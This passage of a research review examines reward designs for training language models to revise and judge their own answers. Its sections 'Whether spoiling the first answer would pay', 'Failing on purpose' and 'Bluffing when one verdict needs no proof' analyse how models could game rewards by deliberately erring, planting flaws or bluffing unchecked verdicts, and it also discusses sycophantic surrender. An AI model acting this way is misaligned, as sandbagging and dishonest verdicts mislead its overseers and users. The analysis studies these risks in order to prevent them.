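*M3-AD* raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 72.6% to 80.3% and that of an 8-billion-parameter one from 66.6% to 80.6%. Balanced accuracy rose about as much or more, so the gains don't come from giving the same verdict more often. Fine-tuning accounts for 3.1 points of the smaller model's gain and 10.8 of the larger one's. For the smaller model, an ablation measures what the rewards for revision added to the other two rewards, which are for accuracy and consistency. An output is consistent if it has the required parts and describes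 a defect only when there is one.

| Other rewards in use | Without the revision payoffs | With them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| Consistency | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy | 77.7% | 74.3% |
| Consistency and accuracy | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Adding the revision rewards raised the score by 4.2 points when the consistency and accuracy rewards were both present, and lowered it by 2.3 or 3.4 points when only one was. *M3-AD* concludes that the three rewards complement each other. However, the consistency and accuracy rewards together surprisingly did worse than either one alone, which suggests that scores may vary by a point or two between runs by chance. Repeated runs would show how much of the 4.2-point gain comes from the revision rewards.

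*M3-AD* also tried three milder reward tables. Two gave +0.5 for a reflection that changed nothing, much as *SRPO* rewards a confirmation, and the third gave 0. All three tended to lead to redundant reflections, and the version with a penalty of 0.5 gave the most robust results.

### What a right first answer is worth

Rewarding a model for fixing its errors can reduce its incentive to get the first answer right. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantified this reduction in *Confident First, Reflective Second*.

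Let a be the share of first answers that are right. As in the previous section, f is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Right final answers come from right first answers that survive and wrong ones that the model fixes, so

final accuracy = a · (1 − d) + (1 − a) · f = f + (1 − f − d) · a

If training gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and nothing else, a right first answer earns 1 − f − d more on average than a wrong one, where f is the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer and d is the chance that it spoils a right one. If f is 0.30, d is 0.05 and 60% of first answers are right, final accuracy is 69%. Raising first-answer accuracy to 70% raises final accuracy by only 6.5 points, to 75.5%, because the model would have fixed some of those errors anyway and spoils some of the new right answers. The reward for getting the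 first answer right therefore shrinks as the model gets better at fixing errors.

A reward for improvement alone goes further. It averages the final accuracy minus the first-answer accuracy:

improvement = f − (f + d) · a

A right first answer now yields an average reward f + d lower than a wrong one, a difference of 0.35 in the example. Raising first-answer accuracy from 60% to 70% therefore lowers the average reward from 0.09 to 0.055. In the problem about multiples of 4 and 6, a model that answers 33 and keeps it gets a reward of 0, while one that answers 41 and then changes it to 33 gets 1.

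Lin and colleagues' results give a sense of how large f and d can be. Their models answer questions about videos from a sample of frames and can then search for more frames before giving a final answer. On one test, their best model searched once more on 424 questions. It fixed 56 wrong answers and spoiled 47 right ones, so f was about 26% and d about 22%. On those questions, a right first answer was worth only about half as much as it would have been without the revision.

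One of the spoiled answers shows why d was so high. The question was how far a traveller had gone, and the model correctly inferred 3,224 miles from a route on a map. It then searched the video, found a graphic reading "254,000 miles", and switched to the option with that figure. The model had read the graphic correctly, but the figure was the length of the railway network in 1916, not the distance travelled.

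### Whether spoiling the first answer would pay

These formulas treat f and d as fixed, but a model that can already produce the right answer could do even better by writing a wrong one first and then correcting it. This would help only if it raised the total reward, including anything the first answer earns. The table compares the rewards discussed so far, using the f and d from the example. It assumes that training credits the first answer with everything the response earns later.

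| Reward | Right both times | Wrong, then right | Worth of a right first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 1 | 1 | +0.65 |
| Improvement only | 0 | 1 | −0.35 |
| SCoRe, second stage, α = 10 | 2 | 11 | −1.85 |
| *SRPO*, revision payoffs only | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.08 |
| *SRPO*, with its first-answer reward | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.58 |

With only its revision payoffs, *SRPO* would give a deliberate error followed by a correction twice as much as a right answer that the model kept. The separate reward of 0.5 for a right first solution reverses this. A model that spoils its first answer and then fixes it loses 0.25, and the length reward, worth at most 0.1, can't make up the difference. More generally, a right first answer is worth

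0.75 − 0.5 · (f + d)

under the full reward. This is negative only if f and d add up to more than 1.5, which would require a model that spoils over half of its right answers while fixing nearly all its wrong ones. Spoiling the first answer therefore doesn't pay under *SRPO*.

The protection has a drawback, because *SRPO* uses a single group advantage for the whole response. If seven of eight rollouts are right throughout and the eighth makes an error and then corrects it, the eighth gets the lowest reward and an advantage of about −2.65. Training then discourages the successful reflection along with the mistake it corrected.

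*M3-AD* has no separate reward for the first answer. A model that calls a defective product normal and then corrects itself receives 1 point more than a model that answers correctly and skips the reflection, and 1.5 points more than one that answers correctly and confirms its answer. The accuracy reward is the same in all three cases because each ends with the right answer. *M3-AD* reports that reflection improved accuracy in all three of its industrial settings. The model could have achieved this by learning to correct real errors or by learning to make errors that it could correct. Telling these apart would require comparing its first answers with those of a model trained without the revision rewards.

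For SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' ablation makes this comparison possible. First-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 60.0% with the bonus and 60.0% without it, so the bonus did not lead the model to spoil its first answers there. The penalty for moving away from the original model may have helped, and so may the low rates of change. SCoRe's final model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 2.3% of its right ones. With α at 10, a right first answer is then worth

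2 − 11 · (0.145 + 0.023) ≈ 0.15

which is barely positive. A model that fixed a quarter of its errors would have had an incentive to make more of them.

Other schemes avoid the problem by limiting what the first answer gets credit for. PAG trains each message only on its own reward and has the model revise only answers it has judged wrong. Bensal and colleagues' method gives the first answer no credit.

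### Protecting the first answer

Lin and colleagues propose a training method, CoFiRE, to keep first answers from getting worse. It rewards the first answer only for its own correctness and separately scores the later text, in which the model decides whether to look again and then revises. Correcting a wrong answer earns 1, changing a correct answer to a wrong one earns −1.5, and switching from one wrong option to another earns −0.2. When a rollout contains an error and then a correction, training discourages the error and reinforces the correction. *SRPO* cannot do both because it uses a single advantage.

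Separate credit may not be enough, because the same network writes both answers and learning to revise can change how it answers in the first place. CoFiRE therefore adds three protections:

- It gives first answers more weight whenever their accuracy falls over 10 points below that of a reference model.
- It trains the model directly to keep answers that the reference model got right.
- When the updates for answering and revising pull in opposite directions, it removes the part of the revision update that conflicts.

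They tested CoFiRE on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. Each cell gives accuracy before and after revision.

| Training | Video-MME | MLVU | LongVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 60.4% → 60.1% | 65.9% → 65.5% | 58.3% → 57.6% |
| Outcome reward with a bonus for fixes | 60.3% → 60.8% | 65.9% → 67.8% | 57.9% → 61.2% |
| CoFiRE | 64.2% → 64.5% | 69.9% → 71.2% | 62.3% → 65.2% |

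CoFiRE's first answers are on average 4.1 points more accurate than those of the model trained with the outcome reward, and its final answers are 3.7 points more accurate. Revision therefore improves accuracy slightly less for CoFiRE than for the other model, so choosing between them by that improvement would favor the model with less accurate final answers.

Lin and colleagues call the underlying problem confidence erosion, but under the outcome reward the first answers mostly just failed to improve, falling by only 0.1, 0.0 and 0.4 points. That baseline also favoured errors more than ordinary outcome-only training does, because its bonus made a corrected error worth more than an answer that was right from the start. The results therefore don't show whether a plain reward for the final answer would hold first answers back as much.

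The ablation on Video-MME suggests that the incentive accounts for only a small part of CoFiRE's total gain of 3.9 points. Giving the first answer its own credit raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 61.0%, less than a fifth of that total. Training on the reference model's right answers added 1.3 points, and removing conflicting updates added 1.2. Two late changes, including sampling the reference model's errors more often, added another point. Several of these changes would probably help even a model that never revised its answers. The 0.7-point gain from the incentive is also uncertain, because each configuration was run only once, on one base model.

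A heavier penalty for changing a correct answer to a wrong one did not protect the first answer's accuracy either. When Lin and colleagues raised the penalty from 1.5 to 2.0, the model searched for new frames a third less often and its final accuracy fell. Even higher penalties nearly stopped it from searching. This makes sense because a penalty on revision changes how often the model revises but doesn't help it answer correctly the first time.

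### Crediting the text between candidate answers

The schemes described so far need a response with a marked first answer and a marked revision. But a reasoning model usually writes one long passage in which it may settle on an answer, doubt it and settle on another. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied CountDown, applied the same idea to such passages. Their method, DASH, finds candidate answers by searching for boxed results and phrases such as "the answer is". It compares each candidate with the reference answer and divides the response where the candidates appear.

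Suppose that a model works out 33, reconsiders, and ends with 41. GRPO would give the whole response the same negative advantage, including the reasoning that found 33. DASH gives credit in pieces:

| Part of the response | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Text leading from one candidate to a right one | Positive, but smaller for repeated confirmations |
| Text leading from one candidate to a wrong one | Negative, growing up to threefold towards the end |
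| Text before the first candidate, final answer right | The ordinary advantage |
| Text before the first candidate, right answer found and then lost | Weakly positive |
| Text before the first candidate, no right answer at any point | None |

A response that reaches the right answer but then abandons it also receives partial credit before the advantages are calculated. The credit is larger the sooner the response ends after abandoning its last correct candidate. This ranks the response above one that never reaches the right answer and below one that ends with it.

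If a response ends correctly, DASH gives its opening text the ordinary advantage whether the first candidate answer was right or wrong. It therefore does little to discourage errors that the model later fixes, but it also doesn't give them an extra reward, as a bonus for improvement does.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia Nemotron model with GRPO and with DR-GRPO, a variant that removes some of GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers. They then added DASH to each.

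| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH raised the average by 0.5 and 1.3 points. On AIME 2025, where models most often abandon a right answer, DR-GRPO alone scored 2.8 points higher than DASH in Lee and colleagues' results, although they write that DASH achieved the best accuracy there. DASH's gains over GRPO were larger for two other models, at 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model and 4.1 for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model. The Nemotron model scored 1.7 points lower on the easier MATH-500 than it did with no training.

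The ablation doesn't clearly support giving each part of the response its own advantage. When Lee and colleagues kept the separate advantages but removed the partial credit for losing a right answer, average accuracy fell to 54.6%, 2.4 points below ordinary GRPO. They didn't report the opposite run, with the partial credit and a single advantage for the whole response, so the partial credit may account for most of the improvement.

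## Paying for the ruling or merely requiring it

Requiring a model to write a verdict may improve its answers even if the verdict doesn't affect its reward, because the model has to recheck its answer before finalizing it. To measure what a verdict reward adds, researchers need a second model that writes the same kind of verdicts but gets no reward for correct ones. Zhu's experiments with database agents included such a comparison. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, a November 2026 paper by Soheil Abbasloo and Peng Cheng of Microsoft Research, makes it on general reasoning questions, with a judgment that comes before the final answer and can change it.

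### An argument in three turns

Abbasloo and Cheng call their method Self-Disagreement. The model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, the same model acts as an opponent. It receives the question and the first answer, but not the reference answer, and argues against the first answer even where the reasoning looks right. Back in the first conversation, the model reads the argument, rules on whether the opponent's final answer is correct, and gives its own final answer. This scheme of thesis, antithesis and synthesis comes from Hegel's philosophy, and Abbasloo (2025) had already used it to test models in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*.

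The ruling is a verdict on the opponent's answer, and it only sometimes settles whether the model's own answer is right. Suppose the model answers 41 to the question about multiples of 4 and 6. If the opponent argues for 33, the true ruling is "correct", which means 41 is wrong. If the opponent argues for 37, the true ruling is "incorrect", although 41 is wrong too. The ruling is a verdict on the model's own answer only when the opponent also arrives at 41.

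Training never updates the model on the opposing turn. If that turn shared the reward, the model could learn to raise weak objections, which are easier to judge. Excluding the turn removes that incentive, but the opponent still changes during training because it uses the same network.

The reward for the other two turns is

reward = β · s + 0.4 · v + t − 0.5 · surrender − 0.5 · refusal

where t, v and s are 1 if the first answer, the ruling and the final answer are right, and 0 otherwise. Surrender is 1 if the model had a right answer and ends with a wrong one. Refusal is 1 if the model was wrong, the opponent was right, and the final answer is still wrong. β is usually 1 but rises to 2 when both sides are wrong, because the model then has to find an answer that neither has proposed. If the program can't read the first answer or the ruling, the whole reward becomes −0.75.

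| First answer | Opponent's answer | Reward for a good outcome | Reward for a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Rejects it and keeps the first answer: 2.4 | Accepts it and switches: 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Accepts it and switches: 1.4 | Rejects it and stays wrong: −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rejects it and finds the right answer: 2.4 | Rejects it and stays wrong: 0.4 |

In both of the first two rows, the good outcome earns 1.9 more than the bad one. Only 0.4 of that comes from the ruling, so a difference of 1.5 would remain without the reward for the ruling. The experiment therefore tests what a verdict reward adds when training already rewards the decision that follows from the verdict. The table also shows that a deliberately wrong first answer can at best earn as much as a right one that the model keeps, whereas under SCoRe's bonus it can earn more.

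### Models that give way too easily

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on problems in mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. They kept only the 476 training questions that the untrained model got right more than 5% and at most 60% of the time.

The main test has 327 held-out questions and 17 challengers. Fifteen are outside models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other two are the untrained model and the tested model itself. The test stores a model's first answer and shows it to every challenger, so only the response to the challenge can vary.

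When the model was right and the challenger wrong, the untrained Qwen model ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and the Gemma model 25.1%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, the figures were 84.1% for Qwen and 93.2% for Gemma. These higher figures are weak evidence of good judgment, since Gemma gave in to most challengers whether they were right or not.

Both rates are necessary, just as error recall has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to resist persuasion. The model then adopted misinformation 15.1% of the time instead of 60.8%, but it also resisted when the other side was right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise counts separately how often a model gives up a right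 answer without new information and how often it corrects a wrong one in response to evidence.

### Training without an opponent

For comparison, Abbasloo and Cheng trained four other versions of each model on the same data. The first answered once and earned a reward if it was right. The second reviewed its answer once and earned a reward for the final answer, with a penalty for abandoning a right one. The third used SCoRe. The fourth, Verify-RL, is the closest to the methods in earlier sections. It judged its own answer as correct or incorrect, answered again, and earned a reward for both the verdict and the answer.

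Each cell gives the percentage for Qwen, then Gemma. The last column averages nine public benchmarks, in which each model faces only its own argument.

| Training | Right answers kept | Right challenges accepted | Final accuracy, 17 challengers | Final accuracy, nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 / 25.1 | 84.1 / 93.2 | 63.5 / 52.1 | 50.0 / 19.9 |
| Single answer | 50.0 / 21.1 | 83.6 / 92.8 | 63.2 / 51.0 | 50.1 / 23.1 |
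| Review without a verdict | 48.5 / 23.4 | 86.3 / 93.2 | 62.7 / 52.9 | 50.8 / 28.5 |
| SCoRe | 49.1 / 28.9 | 86.1 / 90.2 | 63.1 / 54.0 | 53.2 / 31.5 |
| Verdict on its own answer | 49.6 / 26.4 | 86.3 / 92.1 | 64.1 / 53.3 | 52.4 / 29.3 |
| Self-Disagreement | 88.9 / 89.5 | 53.3 / 55.4 | 75.8 / 67.4 | 55.9 / 37.8 |

For Qwen, Verify-RL's first answers on the 327 questions were about 72% accurate, compared with about 73% for Self-Disagreement. Yet it gave up half of its right answers when challengers argued for wrong ones, as the untrained model did. Abbasloo and Cheng conclude that judging itself does not prepare a model for an opposing argument.

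This is a fair conclusion about arguments, but it doesn't come from a test of self-checks. Every model in the table had to respond to an opponent, and only Self-Disagreement had practised that. Also, no version of Verify-RL wrote the verdict without a reward for it. The nearest comparison for a model's verdicts on its own answers is still the SVR ablation by Chen and colleagues, which left the size of the effect uncertain.

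Using more computing power with the untrained models didn't help much either. A majority vote over 64 final answers raised the benchmark averages to 52.2% for Qwen and 23.1% for Gemma. Asking each model for a single review of its final answer left Qwen at 50.1% and lowered Gemma to 18.2%.

### How far stubbornness would get

A model could also raise its final accuracy by ignoring every challenge, the counterpart of always giving the same verdict. The published results imply that the trained Qwen model would have scored 72.9% in the test with 17 challengers if it had always kept its first answer, 2.9 points below its actual 75.8%. The trained Gemma model would have scored 58.4%, 9.0 points below its actual 67.4%.

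Abbasloo and Cheng split each model's gain into a part that comes from better first answers and a part they call skill, which comes from handling the same kind of situation better. They distinguish four situations, such as a model with the right answer facing a challenger with the wrong one. For each situation, π is the share of cases that fall into it, and r is how often the model ends on the right answer in those cases. Skill is the change in r, weighted by the trained model's π and summed over the four situations. Skill came to 11.1 points for Qwen and 14.8 for Gemma, while no other training method scored above 0.2.

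Under the same formula, however, Qwen would earn 8.2 points of skill and Gemma 5.8 if they gave the same first answers and ignored every challenger. Ignoring challengers could therefore account for most of Qwen's gain in skill. The benchmark results also fit this explanation. After arguing with itself, the trained Qwen model was only 0.3 points more accurate than on its first answers (55.9% against 55.6%), and Gemma gained 0.9 points. The untrained models had lost 3.3 and 7.1 points in the same exchange, so training mainly stopped the argument from lowering accuracy.

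However, the models also got better at telling when to hold an answer and when to yield. Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the untrained model's first answers and the same challenges to them, then averaged how often it held when the answer was right and how often it yielded when the answer was wrong. A model that always held or always yielded would score 50%. Self-Disagreement raised this average from 68.7% to 73.8% for Qwen and from 59.0% to 76.2% for Gemma.

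The researchers also biased the untrained models towards their first answers until those models switched answers as rarely as the trained ones. On the nine benchmarks, the biased Gemma model still trailed Self-Disagreement by 7.5 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the challenger and by 4.4 with Claude Haiku 4.5. The biased Qwen model trailed by 12.4 and 8.3 points, although matching the trained model's switching rate required stronger biases than the researchers had planned. The trained models were better at choosing which answers to keep.

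### The reward for the ruling on its own

One run, which Abbasloo and Cheng call Judge, isolates the effect of rewarding the ruling. It uses the same three turns, prompt and penalties as Self-Disagreement, and the model must still write a ruling, but a correct ruling earns 0 instead of 0.4. They trained only Qwen3-8B this way. The next table compares the Judge model with the other Qwen models when each faces its own argument. Surrenders are right answers that became wrong, as a share of all scored cases. The ranges are standard deviations over three training seeds, or over four draws for the untrained model.

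| Training | Surrenders | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 ± 2.3% | 62.8 ± 2.9% |
| Single answer | 13.9 ± 0.5% | 61.7 ± 0.7% |
| Review without a verdict | 15.0 ± 2.4% | 60.7 ± 1.4% |
| SCoRe | 12.2 ± 0.6% | 64.9 ± 0.7% |
| Same exchange, reward for the first answer only | 14.0 ± 1.2% | 61.8 ± 1.5% |
| Ruling required, no reward for it (Judge) | 2.9 ± 0.9% | 70.5 ± 2.3% |
| Self-Disagreement | 1.0 ± 0.3% | 73.5 ± 0.9% |

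Judge achieved about four fifths of the reduction in surrenders and seven tenths of the gain in final accuracy. Rewarding the ruling accounts for the rest, which is 1.9 points for surrenders and 3.0 points for accuracy. The difference in surrenders is clear, but the difference in accuracy is less certain because Judge's results varied a good deal between seeds.

These models also faced different arguments because each one wrote its own. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave them the same first answers and the same challenges from all 17 challengers, the reward's effect looked different.

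| Qwen3-8B, identical challenges | Right answers kept | Right challenges accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Judge | 83.2% | 65.9% | 74.6% |
| Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Self-Disagreement, refusal penalty of 2 | 84.1% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Rewarding the ruling made the model keep its answer 6.2 points more often when it was right, but give it up 7.6 points less often when it was wrong. The average of the two rates fell by 0.7 points (95% interval −1.5 to +0.1), so by this measure the reward didn't improve the model's judgment.

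Another measure is more favourable. If h is the rate of rightly holding and y the rate of rightly yielding, the log odds ratio is

ln(h / (1 − h)) + ln(y / (1 − y))

The measure rose from 2.27 for Judge to 2.47 for Self-Disagreement, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. But it gives extra weight to changes near 100%, so raising h from 83% to 89% counts for more than the larger fall in y. The last row of the table suggests that most of the difference is a change in how readily the model yields. Raising the penalty for refusing a valid challenge from 0.5 to 2 returned the model almost exactly to Judge's position, while it was still rewarded for true rulings.

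The extra firmness improves overall accuracy when wrong challenges are more common. In this test, the untrained Qwen model was right and its challenger wrong in 39.9% of cases, and the reverse was true in 16.4%. With those shares, the two changes together raise accuracy by about 1.2 points. If right and wrong challenges were equally common, they would lower it by 0.7 points.

The reward may explain why the model became firmer. During training, the opponent's answer was right only 39.5% of the time, so a model that always ruled "incorrect" would have earned the reward about 60% of the time. When unsure, the model was therefore more likely to earn the reward by rejecting the opponent's answer. Zhu's bonus may have had a similar effect, since most of the database agents' queries were right and the agents learned to approve nearly all of them. In both experiments, rewarding correct judgments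 made the models stick to their own answers more than merely requiring judgments did.

Persuasion training can produce the same tradeoff without improving judgment. Abbasloo and Cheng tested the 8-billion-parameter model that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had released after training it both to resist and to accept persuasion. Its rate of holding firm was 15.1 points higher than before that training and its rate of yielding was 14.7 points lower, so the average of the two barely changed.

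### Requiring a ruling without a reward

Asking for a ruling improved accuracy even in untrained models. When Abbasloo and Cheng removed that request from the test prompt, the untrained Qwen model and the versions trained without an opponent lost 4.9 to 6.2 points of final accuracy. The untrained Gemma model lost 5.4.

One reason may be that the request makes the model write an assessment of the opposing solution before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model may write before it replies. But the prompt that didn't ask for a ruling also allowed reasoning, so the instruction to examine the opponent's answer could matter as well.

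Other agents have learned to act on written judgments that were not directly rewarded. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained agents on visual puzzles in which they gather evidence before answering. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it still considers possible. The main reward scored only the action, and adding a reward for the list proved unnecessary. When their list still named several possibilities, the trained agents answered anyway on at most 2.2% of turns, compared with 3% to 68% for the untrained models.

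### Comparisons that mix several changes

Abbasloo and Cheng also varied the reward in seven runs of the same three-turn exchange with Qwen3-8B. Each run had one training seed, and one point of accuracy is about three questions.

| What the reward covers | Ruling required | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | No | 69.1% | 60.6% |
| First and final answers | No | 70.3% | 68.2% |
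| Both answers, with the penalties and extra terms | No | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Full reward and a bonus for following the ruling | Yes | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| The same, but with the ruling reward and bonus only when the opponent disagrees | Yes | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| Both answers and the ruling, with different penalties | Yes | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Full Self-Disagreement reward | Yes | 71.0% | 72.2% |

The 12.3-point difference between the third row and the last includes the effects of both requiring the ruling and rewarding it. The third row is also a weak baseline. A plain reward for the two answers did 8.3 points better than the third row's version, which has the penalties and extra terms, so the full method is only 4.0 points ahead of the best run without a ruling. The penalties may work badly when the model doesn't have to assess the opponent first, or the third row's single run may have gone badly.

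Two pairs in the table each differ by one change, but neither isolates the effect of the reward for the ruling. Removing the bonus for following the ruling raised final accuracy by 3.7 points. Restricting the ruling reward and that bonus to cases of disagreement raised it by 1.5 points.

The rate at which a model copies its opponent's answer has the same limitation. It was 0.693 when training rewarded only the first answer and 0.705 when the ruling was removed from training. With a reward for the ruling, it fell to between 0.393 and 0.419. Abbasloo and Cheng offer this as evidence that the models didn't gain by copying the opponent more often. They give no copying rate for Judge, so the drop could come from writing a ruling at all rather than from the reward for it. Judge kept right answers almost as often as the full method, so it probably copied much less too. A lower rate isn't always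 better, since a model should adopt the opponent's answer when that answer is right and its own is wrong.

Another run replaced the opponent's argument with a fixed passage that called the solution insufficiently rigorous but named no error and proposed no answer. It gained 2.7 points over the untrained model on the nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for the full method, so some of the benefit comes from practice at being contradicted. But the run also made the ruling trivial, because the verifier always counts a passage without an answer as wrong. A model that always rules "incorrect" gets the full 0.4 reward, and once every rollout does so, that reward cancels out in the group advantage. The 3.2-point gap therefore reflects the loss of both a real argument and a useful reward for the ruling.

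The opponent didn't need to be a stronger model. When Abbasloo and Cheng used Qwen3-14B to write the opponent's arguments during training, the gain was 5.1 points, slightly less than when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote them itself.

The trained Qwen model called its opponent correct in 41.8% of training cases, when the true share was 39.5%, and in 62.0% of held-out cases, when the true share was 60.4%. The model rewarded only for its first answer was off by 24 points in training and 17 on held-out cases. But matching the overall share doesn't make individual rulings accurate. A model that called its opponent correct whenever the two agreed could also follow the true share, because the two would agree on the right answer more often on easier questions.

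### Whether training spoiled the first answers

Abbasloo and Cheng had seen models in their own experiments spoil first answers to correct them, so they compared the accuracy of first answers at matching points in training. They found no drop in the runs with an opponent. On the nine benchmarks, the trained Qwen model's first answers were right 55.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% before training and 54.1% to 55.3% with the other training methods. Gemma's first-answer accuracy rose from 27.0% to 36.9%, compared with 32.9% to 37.1% with the other methods.

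Abbasloo and Cheng treat this as a safeguard rather than a result, because first answers improved in every run, including the one that rewarded nothing after the first answer. They also acknowledge that the checks on first answers, copying and formatting are one-sided, since a model that refused every valid challenge would pass all of them.

The method also raised final accuracy on four other models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, by 2.3 to 15.1 points, but none of them had a Judge run, so the effect of the ruling reward can't be separated out. All the training used questions with a reference answer. The reward for a right final answer doubles when neither the model nor its challenger had the right answer, but the trained models still rarely found it in that case. Qwen did so 4.3% of the time, up from 3.5%, and Gemma 3.8%, down from 10.1%.

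## How rewards for verdicts can be gamed

Rewarding correct verdicts made the verdicts of Abbasloo and Cheng's model firmer without clearly improving its judgment. A model can also earn the reward by making its answer easier to judge.

### Failing on purpose

Suppose a rollout earns 1 for a right answer and a bonus c for a true verdict, and both count towards everything in the rollout, as in RefGRPO. A model that deliberately writes a wrong answer and calls it incorrect earns c for certain. In the opening example, it could answer 7 without counting anything and add that 7 is wrong. If it makes a real attempt, with a chance p of being right and a chance q of judging the result correctly, it earns p + c · q on average. Trying therefore pays only if

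p > c · (1 − q)

| Verdict accuracy (q) | Success rate needed with c = 0.1 | Success rate needed with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 40% |
| 80% | 2% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 5% |

This condition is derived from the payoffs, not from a failure observed in training. The incentive to fail on purpose resembles the incentive to spoil a first answer to correct it later. With Zhu's bonus of 0.1, deliberate failure could raise the reward only on questions that the agent almost never solves. With a bonus of 1, a model that judges 80% of its answers correctly would get more reward by failing on purpose on questions it solves less than a fifth of the time.

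The model can usually earn more by making a real attempt and calling it incorrect than by failing deliberately. The attempt earns p + c · (1 − p) on average, which is more than c whenever c is below 1 and the model has any chance of success. Deliberate failure is then never the best strategy, although it can still beat an attempt followed by a poor verdict. When c is 1, the two options earn the same, and a penalty for long responses would favour deliberate failure. When c is above 1, deliberate failure earns more on any question that the model gets right less than half the time.

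Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, considered the same danger for a model that states its confidence. If k is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

y − (k − y)²

Under a squared penalty, a model that states its true chance of success, p, earns p² on average. Failing on purpose and stating zero confidence earns 0, so trying earns more whenever p is above 0. With a logarithmic penalty, which is much harsher on uncertain answers, trying earns more only when p is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues used the squared penalty to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about several paragraphs of text. It got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% after outcome-only training, so it can't have failed on purpose very often. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

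The calculation changes if the reward also requires good reasons for the verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a proof and then an analysis of that proof in one rollout. The proof's score has a weight of 0.76 and the analysis's score 0.24, which makes c about 0.32. The analysis earns full marks only if it rates the proof correctly and the flaws it lists are real. When an honest attempt is wrong, the model must therefore find the flaw, whereas it can easily name a flaw that it planted. On a problem where its proofs score 2% on average, trying would earn more reward than planting a flaw only if its analyses scored at least about 94%. The model's results give no sign that it learned to fail on purpose. With heavy computation at test time, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition.

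Scoring the verdict in a separate pass, as RISE does, removes the direct incentive to fail deliberately. A deliberate failure then gets only the score for a wrong answer, so an attempt with any chance of success does better on average. The separate advantages in PAG and GRPO-Verif have the same effect.

### Bluffing when one verdict needs no proof

Most of the verdict rewards so far check either verdict against a reference answer. In some tasks, though, a program can confirm only one of the two verdicts. Tests can prove that code has a bug, for example, but not that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what a model learns when it is rewarded for the unconfirmed verdict anyway.

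In the code task, the model judges a short Python function it is given, not its own answer. The function is either correct or has one change that introduces a bug. If the model answers "correct", it earns a reward of b without any check, so it also earns b when it bluffs by calling a buggy function correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a program confirms the failure and nothing otherwise.

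Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. An honest attempt on a buggy function then earns p · r on average, so GRPO favours honesty over bluffing only if

p · r / b > 1

With b = 0.5, r = 1 and p = 0.4, the ratio is 0.8 and training encourages the bluff.

The correct functions complicate this comparison. There "correct" is the true verdict, and reinforcing it makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy functions too. Bottman and Oblomkov derive that a training step makes the model more honest when

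p̃ · r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W₀ · g) / (W₁ · b)

p̃ is the success rate with more weight on the functions that still draw both verdicts. If h is the chance that the model calls a function buggy, W₀ is the sum of h · (1 − h) over the correct functions and W₁ is the same sum over the buggy ones. Both shrink as the model's verdicts become unanimous. g is how much more the true verdict earns than the false one on correct functions, and s measures how strongly an update on one kind of function carries over to the other. As the model settles on "correct" for the correct functions, κ falls towards zero and the simpler comparison remains.

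They tested that comparison in seven conditions. Two used code, and four used Datalog, a logic task in which the model could claim that a statement follows from given rules without proving it. The seventh used school mathematics, with "I don't know" as the safe answer and a penalty for wrong answers. A run counted as surviving if the model gave the honest response on at least 60% of the relevant items at the end of the run, and as collapsed if it did so on at most 20%. The ratios in the table use the value of p before training.

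| Task and model | p | Nearest ratio where every run collapsed | Nearest ratio where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, 3-billion-parameter Qwen | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
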